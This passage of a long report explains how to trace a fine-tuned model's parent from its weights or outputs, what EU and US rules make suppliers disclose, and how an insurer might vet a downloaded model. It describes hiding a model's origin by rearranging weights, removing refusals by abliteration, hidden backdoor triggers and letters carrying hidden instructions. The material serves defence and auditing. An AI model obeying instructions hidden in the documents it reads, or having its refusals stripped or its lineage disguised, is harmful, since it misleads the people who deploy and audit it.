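About half of the model pairs in Cisco's test were related. When few of the scanned models are related, most matches can be false, as with scans for backdoors. Suppose a company learns that a popular model has a flaw and scans 1,000 models to find its descendants. If 10 of them are descendants, the test's error rates imply that the kit would find nine or ten, but would also flag about 18 of the other 990. Only about a third of the flagged models would be related.

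| Share of 1,000 scanned models that are related | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 473 | 9 | 98% |
| 10% | 95 | 16 | 85% |
| 1% | 9 | 18 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 5% |

These figures are rough because the false-match rate comes from a single error. The true rate could be well under 1% or nearly 10%, and it may be lower for ordinary pairs than for the difficult ones in Cisco's test. Most related pairs scored close to 1, so a company could act first on the highest-scoring pairs and ask for other evidence before acting on the rest.

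Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 public models with eight possible parents. Their tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where that parent was among the eight, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. However, they were testing their own tool, and with so few comparisons the actual false-match rate could still be as high as about 3%. They took the correct answers from the models' developers' documentation instead of the `base_model` field, which was a good choice because the tool is meant to check that field.

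The tool also takes only about two minutes on a 7-billion-weight model. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes from selected positions instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes.

### Why a score needs a background

In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how much the weights vary within each attention layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis later disappeared from the web.

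The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious but not conclusive. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated pairs usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, and models with a known relationship score above 0.9. A direct cosine of 0.998 is much stronger evidence, because unrelated models score much lower on direct cosine than on this measure. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore show the scores of unrelated models beside every result. Their tool also gives no firm answer when the estimated probability of descent is between 50% and 90%.

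### Finding the ingredients of a merge

For a merge, the closest match identifies only part of the lineage. Bin Adil and Aamir found that they could often work out which models were merged and in what proportions. If a merge is 70% model A and 30% model B, every sampled weight is approximately 0.7 times A's weight plus 0.3 times B's. Software can search for the proportions that best fit hundreds of thousands of sampled weights.

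Merged models usually share an ancestor, so A and B are almost identical and the proportions are hard to estimate. Requiring the proportions to add up to 1 solves most of this problem. The calculation can then subtract the common ancestor's weights from every model and compare only the changes from each round of fine-tuning, which tend to differ a lot between models.

For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the real ones. The method needs fingerprints of every likely parent, and it can't separate two parents whose changes are nearly the same. It also rejects merges that stack layers from different models, because their layers no longer line up.

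### When someone hides the parent

Someone who wants to pass off a fine-tune as an original model can rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small parts that each calculate one number. Reordering these units, and rearranging their connections in the same way, leaves the output unchanged but alters the cosine, which compares weights by position. For example, reordering the four-weight fine-tune from earlier as (2, 3.1, −2.1, −0.9) lowers its cosine with the parent from 0.999 to 0.03.

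The basic test by Zhu and colleagues also depends on position. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the order of the pairs should be random, so the researchers can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of finding at least this much agreement by chance.

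The test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent, for all 69 related pairs in the Llama collection. One of the models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2, so a model's parent can still be detectable after heavy further training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

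To deal with deliberate rearrangement, Zhu and colleagues added a second test that uses two weight matrices in each layer. Anyone who reorders the hidden units has to reorder both matrices in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the two models' hidden units twice, once using each matrix's activity, and checks whether the results agree. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated all the related pairs of models in the collection from the unrelated ones. It also still detected the relationship when the researchers took a Llama fine-tune and replaced the part of a layer containing these matrices with a wider, newly trained version, repeating the experiment for each of the 32 layers.

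That is good evidence that simple disguises fail, though someone could still find a change that the researchers didn't try. Bin Adil and Aamir cite successful attacks on fingerprints that researchers had believed robust, and they don't claim that their own tool can resist every attempt. The tool includes one measurement that stays the same when the weights are rearranged. If this measurement shows a strong match while the direct cosine is low, the uploader may have rearranged the weights to hide the model's origin.

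The tests by Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a model's parent from its child or sibling. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by comparing two related models and picking the one that looks more like a model from which others have branched. In tests on 176 models from 16 families, it identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Release dates can often identify the parent too, but they aren't reliable if someone re-uploads an old model under a new name.

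### Tests that need only a model's responses

A company that rents a model can't compare the model's weights with those of possible parents, but it can compare their responses. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models short random prompts and compared only the first token of each response. If a model and its suspected parent produce the same first token for 600 of 1,000 prompts, their similarity is 0.6.

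That number means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree often. The researchers therefore also measured the model's similarity to a set of independently trained control models. They reported a match only if the suspected parent was more similar to the model than every control was, by a statistically significant margin after correcting for multiple comparisons.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, almost all the matches were correct. With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also reported more false matches, because it began to detect small similarities unrelated to descent.

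The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. If someone tests a medical model against general-purpose controls, for example, any other medical model may look like its parent.

Zhu and colleagues got worse results from a simpler comparison of outputs. By their measure, Llama 2 was further from its descendant CodeLlama than from two separately trained models. This shows why a team shouldn't rely on two models sounding alike to judge lineage. It doesn't contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who used controls to judge what level of similarity was unusual.

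*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a newer test that uses multiple-choice questions. It selects questions to which the possible parent confidently gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and which unrelated models tend to answer differently. An unusual shared mistake is better evidence of common descent than a shared right answer, because unrelated models can easily agree on right answers.

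In one example, Qwen2.5-7B's instruct version gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap narrowed to 32 against 21. Across 770 pairs, the test detected 87.8% of related models at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. It detected 93.5% in a separate set of comparisons that varied the prompts and other settings, as real products do.

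At the 1% setting, if one in 100 suspect models descends from the parent, slightly more than half of the matches will be wrong. A match is more likely to be correct for a customer who already has a reason to suspect a particular parent than for one who tests every supplier.

Neither study measured what happens when a supplier tries to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues note that a supplier could add noise to the model's output, while Stemma assumes that the supplier doesn't detect the test questions and change the responses to them. The published error rates therefore apply to suppliers who haven't disclosed a parent model but aren't disguising it. Nikolić and colleagues also tested only models with up to 4 billion weights, so their results may not apply to a product as large as Composer 2.

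Developers can also recognise descendants of their own models by adding a watermark before release, which *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, or by using the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). These tests give exact results, but they are costly to run and need information about the parent's training data, which an application team rarely has.

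### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

In August 2026, Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour, tested whether a model's parent can still be detected after another company has trained and renamed the model. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents their origins. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights.

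Cisco compared weights, using the identity score without the configuration screen. VAIL gave every model the same input and built a fingerprint from the scores each gave to possible next tokens. Each company then ranked the models in its catalogue by similarity to each Nemotron model. VAIL defined a Nemotron model's neighbourhood as the 100 nearest of 1,159 models, and Cisco used the 15 nearest of 184. Each company then counted the share of the neighbourhood that belonged to the Qwen family.

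| Documented parent of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by behaviour (VAIL) | Qwen share by weights (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. If parentage made no difference, an ordering this clear would appear by chance about once in 50,000 tries for VAIL and once in 100,000 for Cisco. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because many Nemotron models are close variants of one another. The Qwen-based models may also be more similar to Qwen than the percentages suggest, because other Qwen-based Nemotron models take up places in the neighbourhood but aren't counted as Qwen.

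Individual models varied widely around these averages. In Cisco's results, Qwen's share ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a team couldn't use this share to identify a particular model's parent. The team would learn more by comparing that model directly with each candidate parent.

The models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue did, although their weights were no closer to Qwen's than average. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training text. Chang and colleagues treat this explanation only as a possibility, and the study can't rule out others, such as differences between the two catalogues.

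Cisco writes in its announcement, "Similarity is evidence, not causal proof." Models can behave alike because they learned from the same data or the same teacher model. Even when two models have similar weights, Cisco's definition requires further evidence before anyone declares that one descends from the other, such as the developer's documentation, a detailed comparison of the files or a recognised independent analysis.

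### A near-perfect match can be unsafe

A model can match its parent almost perfectly even after someone has deliberately removed its refusals. Han and Takahashi's safety patch strengthens a model's refusal direction, v, by changing a weight matrix W to W + λv(vᵀW). Setting λ to −1 would instead delete that direction from the layer's output, which is the basic idea behind abliteration.

Removing the refusal direction from a layer that outputs 4,096 numbers takes out one direction of 4,096. If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between the original and edited matrices is √(1 − 1/4,096), or about 0.9999. If the refusal direction holds ten times an even share, the cosine is still about 0.999. Both figures are higher than the 0.998 for the ordinary 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, so a reviewer who chose the file with the closest match could choose the one without refusals.

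A lineage test can't replace a file signature either, because it is designed to give a high score despite changes.

Lineage testing is mainly useful for identifying the parent model that a team should compare its fine-tune with. The team can then give both models the same harmful requests and see whether the fine-tune refuses less often. The team needs to know the exact parent, as the comparison of Aegis with the wrong parent showed, but fingerprints don't always distinguish close relatives. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tune matches two versions of Mistral 7B equally well. After a scan has identified the family, the team should therefore compare its model's weights directly with those of each released version.

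A lineage test can also list a flawed parent's likely descendants, including some whose model cards name no parent. Chang and colleagues stress that descent shows only how a flaw might have reached a model, so each descendant still needs its own test.

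## What laws and purchasing rules make suppliers disclose

A team shouldn't have to work out a model's parent from its weights if the supplier already knows it. The European Union's AI Act and US federal purchasing rules both require suppliers to disclose some information about their models. But for an ordinary community fine-tune, buyers can't rely on either set of rules to learn the name of the parent model or what the later training changed.

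### What the EU AI Act requires of a model's provider

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a company uploads its model to a hub, the company, not the hub, is the provider. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is typical for a model with a billion weights trained on a lot of data.

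A provider has to write technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation for companies includes the model's intended tasks, size, licence and training data. The Act's list of required items doesn't include a parent model, but the Commission's template for the public summary has an entry for any models the new one was made from. Evaluation results go in the documentation for regulators, who receive it on request.

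An application team that doesn't get the documentation it is owed can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

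The second set of documentation is for companies that integrate the model into their own systems. A customer who only uses a finished product, such as a law firm that subscribes to an assistant, can read the public summary but isn't entitled to the rest.

### What open models are exempt from

A provider doesn't have to write either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary because, as the Commission points out, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

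The licence has to be open, and it doesn't qualify if large users need an additional licence or if some uses require a separate commercial one. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail because some hosting businesses need their own agreement with Moonshot. Kimi K2.5's licence is harder to classify. It only requires very successful products to display the model's name, and the Commission accepts conditions that ensure attribution.

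The Act exempts open models partly because it treats them as already transparent. They are partly transparent, since anyone with the weights can test a model's lineage and behaviour. But the usage information a provider must publish covers the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it. A provider can publish all of this without mentioning safety tests.

The Act's rules on disclosing safety risks also mostly leave out small models. Chae and colleagues note that these rules mainly apply above the 10²⁵ threshold, and that a similar Californian law starts at 10²⁶.

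### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new one. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

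Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of this, 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

| For a model with 8 billion weights | Operations | Tokens of training text |
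|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 15 trillion |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 trillion |
| Fallback threshold, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 700 billion |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 100 million |

Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. In this example, the fallback is about a seventh of the real threshold, but the fine-tune's compute is still almost 7,000 times below the fallback.

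A full fine-tune doesn't change the number of weights, so the test amounts to comparing the number of tokens used for fine-tuning with the number used to train the original model. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat people who modify small and large models equally. Even very heavy further training can fall below it. A trillion tokens, roughly what HUMAIN used for its Arabic training, would exceed the threshold only if MiniMax had trained the original model on fewer than 3 trillion. That is a fifth of the number used for the 8-billion-weight model in the example.

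Practically no community fine-tune will come near the threshold, so under the guidelines its maker normally doesn't have to provide documentation or a summary. The original provider's documents describe the original model, not the fine-tune. Merging models and editing a model's weights to remove its refusals require no training. The threshold measures how much work someone did on a model, which is a poor guide to how much less safe the model became. LeetCoder and Sushi-Coder, for example, became much less safe with only an adapter.

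The Commission set the threshold this high because it expects a modification of that size to change the model in ways that regulators and application teams need to know about, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. It accepts that few modifications currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", since people may use more compute for fine-tuning in future.

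A much lower threshold could also reduce disclosure. Many people who upload derived models are probably hobbyists. If declaring a parent model meant taking on a provider's duties, some would stop publishing and others would leave the parent field empty. A small duty to name the parent and describe the new data would be easier to justify, because an uploader could meet it in a few lines, but the guidelines have no such intermediate level.

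### Composer 2 under the EU rules

Composer 2 may be one of the few models above the threshold. If Cursor did use about three times as much compute as Moonshot, it used about nine times the amount that makes a modifier a provider. Cursor would have difficulty arguing that a coding model isn't general-purpose, because the Commission counts code as text and the parent model can do far more than write code.

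If the Act did apply, Cursor's duties would cover only its own modification, including the new training data, and it should have named Kimi K2.5 in its public summary. A European customer could then have identified the parent model without intercepting any traffic. The summary still wouldn't have shown whether Composer 2 refused the same requests as Kimi. In March 2026, the Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone for not publishing a summary.

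An application team can become a model's provider without training anything. Some developers exclude the EU when they release a model. If a company outside the EU builds such a model into its product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. A team that downloads a repackaged copy could easily miss the exclusion, because restrictions in the original licence often don't appear on the copy's page.

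### Suppliers to high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The maker of such a system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

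A maker could use this agreement to get the parent model's name, a description of the later training, and safety test results for the exact file. The Act doesn't list these items, so the maker has to know to ask for them. The maker also needs a supplier who will sign the agreement, and the owner of an account that converts thousands of models is unlikely to sign.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

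### What US agencies must ask for

The US government can set conditions as a buyer. In December 2025, the director of the White House budget office told federal agencies what to request when they buy a language model (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The memo carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so it focuses on whether models are truthful and politically neutral.

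Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report biased or untruthful responses. When a model is part of another product, they must also ask how it was developed and how it operates. The answers might reveal the parent model, but the memo includes no instruction to ask for it.

An agency that needs more can choose from a longer list. One item is "any training or development that occurred outside the United States", including the type of activity and the country. A complete answer for Composer 2 would have included Moonshot's work in China, although Cursor could have given the country without naming Kimi. Another item covers controls that a vendor has added to someone else's model, with fine-tuning listed as an example. This is the closest the memo comes to covering what later training changed, but it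 applies only to the vendor's own additions, so it could miss a fine-tune the vendor had downloaded from a third party.

The requirements don't apply to models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence. Agencies should still examine these models before using them, but the memo leaves the procedure to each agency. It also advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose weights, which a buyer would need for a weight-based lineage test. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for applying the memo to the department's purchases.

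### The GSA clause: from a ban to a preference

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use to make purchases. In 2026 it published two drafts and then a final version of a clause for AI contracts.

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to "use only American AI Systems", defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned any components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Composer 2 would almost certainly have failed this test because of Kimi's weights, but the agency might never have found out, because contractors didn't have to list parent models. They only had to list the AI systems they used and say whether anyone had adapted them to foreign or commercial rules.

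In June, GSA replaced the ban with a requirement to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, would be acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control. However, companies controlled by an adversary government couldn't develop or operate the core model (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). A model's starting weights would be hard to call "incidental", but Cursor could have argued that after so much further training the core model was its own.

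The June draft also came closer to revealing a parent model. Contractors would have had to disclose every language model they used and the companies filling four roles, normally within 120 days of starting work, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. One role is the developer, which Crowell & Moring describe as the company that designs, trains or makes available the "foundational model". For Composer 2, that could mean Moonshot, whose name would have led the agency to Kimi, or Cursor, whose name would have told the agency nothing new. The draft let contractors withhold trade secrets, and a supplier might claim that its choice of parent model was one.

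The June draft had a stronger rule on changes in behaviour than the budget office's memo. It required contractors to report, within seven days, any change they identified that materially weakened the model's safety guardrails. But the rule covered only changes to a model already in use under the contract, so it would not have required a contractor to report that a fine-tuner had weakened the model's refusals before the government bought it.

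Suppliers objected to the June draft because the prime contractor had to pass its terms on to every company in the chain or get written confirmation that each company had met them. The contractors' group PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with anyone in the chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors use models they don't own and can answer only for what they control. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia worried the clause might exclude open-source AI altogether.

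These are fair objections to making a contractor vouch for how someone else trained a model, but they are much weaker against making it disclose which model it downloaded, because it already has that information.

GSA issued the final clause around the end of September, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October and includes some of the changes industry requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The June terms may therefore no longer apply.

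### Country of origin, lineage or test results

Some US politicians want to go back to a firmer rule on origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Cursor as one example. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendation is not law and doesn't require suppliers to disclose anything.

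Buyers have good reasons to ask where a supplier is based. The country determines which courts can enforce a contract and which government can order the supplier to hand over data or alter a hosted model. The answer is also easy to check. A government might reasonably avoid models from a rival state even if they pass every test, because tests can miss a backdoor.

Access to data is much less of a worry when a company downloads a model and runs it itself, because the original publisher may have no continuing access to the model, as Chang and colleagues point out. Backdoors are a worry for both downloaded models and their descendants, since some backdoors survive further training. A rule based only on the publisher's country would miss those descendants. It would approve Composer 2, as well as the NVIDIA models that started from Alibaba's Qwen. Anyone who wants to exclude Chinese weights therefore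 has to ask about a model's lineage first.

A lineage rule would require suppliers to name the exact parent model. The buyer could then look up its licence and known flaws and, with access to the weights, check the supplier's answer. Chang and colleagues argue that the evidence required should depend on the risk the rule is meant to control. They suggest examining lineage, training data and behaviour for inherited weaknesses, and using a bill of materials backed by technical checks for purchasing. Cisco has an interest in this because it makes a lineage-testing tool, but the argument applies whichever tool a buyer uses.

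A buyer can't tell from a model's lineage alone whether later training weakened its refusals. Test results can show this if the same test was run on both the parent model and the file the buyer will receive. A supplier can still choose tests that its model passes, so the buyer should be able to run its own tests.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies borrow this part of the GSA clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests by the buyer. A company negotiating such a contract could also ask for the name of the parent model and run the same tests on it before the first version goes into use. Otherwise, the company would compare each new version only with the last one and would not learn what the original fine-tuning changed.

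## An intake check for one downloaded model, step by step

A company that buys a model can ask its supplier about it, but a team that downloads one from a hub usually has to find the answers itself. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for staff who want to use a downloaded model with university data, connect it to internal systems or build it into their work.

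### What Oxford requires

Before downloading a model, staff check the publisher's history, the parent model, the training data and the licence, and record the exact version. They compare the files' hashes with those in the original repository, scan the files for malicious code, and search incident databases for the model and its relatives. They first run the model in an isolated environment without real passwords or sensitive data. Before deployment, they run structured tests that include attempts to trick the model, and they give it only the access it needs. They also record an owner, the approved use and version, a risk rating and a review date.

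Staff then answer three questions. Can they trace where the model came from and what it was trained on? Has it behaved acceptably in tests that reflect real use, including adversarial tests? Does it have a named owner, a documented version and a review date? If the answer to the first question is no, they should not proceed. If the answer to either of the others is no, they return to the relevant step.

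Oxford leaves some important decisions to the people filling in the checklist. It requires a named owner but doesn't say who approves the model, so the person who wants to use it could also approve it. It doesn't set a number of test prompts or a pass mark. Staff have to identify the model's parent but don't have to run the same tests on it, so they could miss a drop in safety from parent to fine-tuned model.

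The question about training data is also hard to apply. Few models on Hugging Face come with a named training dataset, and many large developers describe their data only in general terms. A strict reading would rule out most public models, so staff have to decide how much detail is enough, and two careful people could easily disagree.

Other published guidance fills some of these gaps but is less useful as a procedure. *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), lists facts to record about an AI system, such as hashes and security measures, but doesn't set out the order of the work or end with a decision. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) describes AI Risk Scanning, a framework with fields for the declared parent model, jailbreak test results and evaluation settings. A team could combine Oxford's steps with those fields and add a comparison with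 the parent model.

### Recording the files and finding the parent

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that drafts replies to letters about claims. An engineer finds Alder-8B-Claims, published by an account called hexmoor. According to the model card, it is a fine-tune of Alder-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from a company called Alder. These names and the results below are invented.

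The insurer first names an owner for the model and a second person, from outside the project, to approve it. The owner writes down the intended use, in which staff read and correct every draft before sending it.

The owner then records the commit identifier of the repository's current version and downloads that version to an isolated machine. There, the owner calculates a SHA-256 hash for each file, including the configuration and conversation template. The hashes match those on the hub, so the download is intact. The repository has no signature to identify the publisher, but the account is three years old and links to a small consultancy, whose website links back to it. The owner also saves a copy of the model card and licence in case the page disappears.

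Alder has released two versions of its instruct model, 1.0 and 1.1, and hexmoor's card doesn't specify which one hexmoor fine-tuned. The owner compares the fine-tune's weights with both versions, with Alder's pre-instruct model and with an unrelated model of the same shape. The cosine similarity is 0.999 with version 1.1, 0.991 with version 1.0, 0.972 with the pre-instruct model and 0.002 with the unrelated one. Together with the card, this makes version 1.1 very likely to be the parent, so the owner will test the fine-tune against it.

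### Reading the card and scanning the files

Next, the owner checks the model card against a fixed list of required facts, so that missing facts are easy to notice.

| Required fact | What hexmoor's card contains | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and exact version | Parent named, version missing | Records version 1.1, on the evidence of the weights |
| Aim of the training | "Polite, clear claims letters" | Accepts it |
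| Training data | "12,000 letters", no source | Writes to hexmoor |
| Safety tests of these weights | A section copied from Alder's card | Records "none" |
| Licence and forbidden uses | Apache 2.0 | Checks Alder's licence too |
| Conversation template | Included | Uses it in the tests |

When the owner asks about the data, hexmoor replies that another language model wrote the letters and that none of the examples contained a refusal. The owner now knows where the training data came from and has reason to suspect that refusals have weakened. If hexmoor hadn't replied, the insurer would have had to either stop, as Oxford's first question requires, or record a signed exception.

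The scan takes a few minutes. All the weights are in the Safetensors format, and the repository contains no Python code. Cisco says its own scanner for Hugging Face models looks for attempts to run code when a file opens, take control of the computer or contact other machines, and for code hidden inside nested files. The scan finds none of these in hexmoor's files. The next tests check how the model responds to harmful requests.

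### Testing 500 harmful requests

The owner gives both models the same 500 harmful requests. Some are general, and others are specific to the product, such as requests for a forged repair invoice or another customer's address. Both models run with the assistant's system prompt, template and settings, because a test under a standard safety prompt would measure a setup the insurer won't use.

Two colleagues decide whether each response complies, without knowing which model wrote it. This takes longer than using an AI judge, but the AI judges in Han and Takahashi's audit disagreed too often to show whether a difference of a few percentage points was real. The owner also tests responses to 300 harmless requests, many of which sound alarming ("How do I claim for a car that somebody set on fire?"), and to 100 letters that each contain a hidden instruction to the model.

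| Test | Parent | Fine-tune | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a harmful request | 10 of 500 (2%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | +5 points (2.5 to 7.5) |
| Refused a harmless request | 6 of 300 (2%) | 9 of 300 (3%) | +1 point (−1.5 to 3.5) |
| Followed a hidden instruction | 8 of 100 (8%) | 11 of 100 (11%) | +3 points (−5 to 11) |

The interval shows how much the choice of prompts could have affected the result. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates and n is the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). For the harmful requests, that is √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.07 × 0.93/500), or about 0.013. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either side of the 5-point difference. Zero is well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the fine-tune's higher rate.

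With 50 prompts and the same rates, the margin would be about 8 points and the interval would run from −3 to 13. The parent would have complied with about one prompt and the fine-tune with three or four. The formula is crude for such small counts, but a more exact one wouldn't make the result conclusive. The team couldn't tell whether the fine-tune was less safe, and might wrongly report no difference. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

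Because both models received the same requests, the owner can compare them request by request. If the fine-tune complied with the same 10 requests as the parent and 25 others, the interval narrows to roughly 3.1 to 6.9. The owner learns more from reading those 25 requests than from the narrower interval. If most of them ask for forged documents, the training on letters has probably taught the model to write any letter it is asked for, and the owner can test for that next.

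The other two results are less clear. The fine-tune doesn't seem to refuse many more harmless requests than its parent, though an increase of 3 points is still possible. The test with hidden instructions is too small to compare the models, but it does show that both sometimes obey instructions hidden in a stranger's letter, which matters for deciding what the assistant may do.

### What a perfect score would leave open

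If the fine-tune had refused all 500 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. A model with that rate refuses each request with a probability of 0.994, so its chance of refusing 500 in a row is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. In a product that received 10,000 similar requests a month, the model could comply with up to about 60 of them.

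Even the 0.6% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, so it gives almost no protection against a hidden trigger. If someone trained the model to recommend paying any claim that contains a certain phrase, and none of the 500 prompts includes that phrase, the model can pass every time. Adding another 5,000 ordinary prompts would lower the limit to about 0.05% and still not find the trigger. The phrase may be rare in normal use, but the person who planted the trigger can include it in every letter.

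### Accept, repair, restrict or reject

Before the test, the insurer had decided that the fine-tune could comply with harmful requests at most 2 percentage points more often than the parent. Choosing the limit afterwards would have made it tempting to pick one the model met. The whole interval for the increase lies above 2 points, so the insurer can't simply accept the model.

Before spending time on a repair, the owner checks whether the fine-tune is worth keeping. Claims staff compare drafts from the fine-tune and Alder's own model for 200 real letters, with names removed. They prefer the fine-tune's drafts for 130 letters, a clear advantage. If preferences had been evenly split, the insurer could have used Alder's model and ended the check there.

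The owner tries to repair the model with a safety patch that strengthens refusals. The patched model is a new model, so it goes through all the tests again. It complies with only 15 of the 500 harmful requests, but it now refuses 24 of the 300 harmless ones (8%), including ordinary questions about arson and theft. That is a serious fault for an insurer, so the owner drops the patch.

That leaves restricting the model or rejecting it. The insurer approves the unpatched model only for use by trained staff, who write the requests and read every draft. Rejecting it would be better if customers talked to the assistant directly. The assistant can't send letters, change a claim or look up other customers, which limits the damage if it follows an instruction hidden in a letter. The approver signs the decision, and the owner sets a review for six months later.

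The record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the check. It includes the commit identifier, file hashes, evidence for the parent model, the system prompt, all test prompts and responses, the restrictions, and any unanswered questions. The servers load only files whose hashes match the record.

The checks to repeat later depend on what changes. If the insurer compresses the model to 4 bits, the files get a new hash and the behavioural tests need repeating. A new system prompt doesn't change the files, so only the tests need repeating. If the insurer wanted to let customers use the assistant, it would have to reconsider its decision even if no file had changed. Oxford also wants staff to plan how they will handle security notices about the parent model. To do this, they need an inventory that links each fine-tune to its parent.

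### Putting the record into an AI bill of materials

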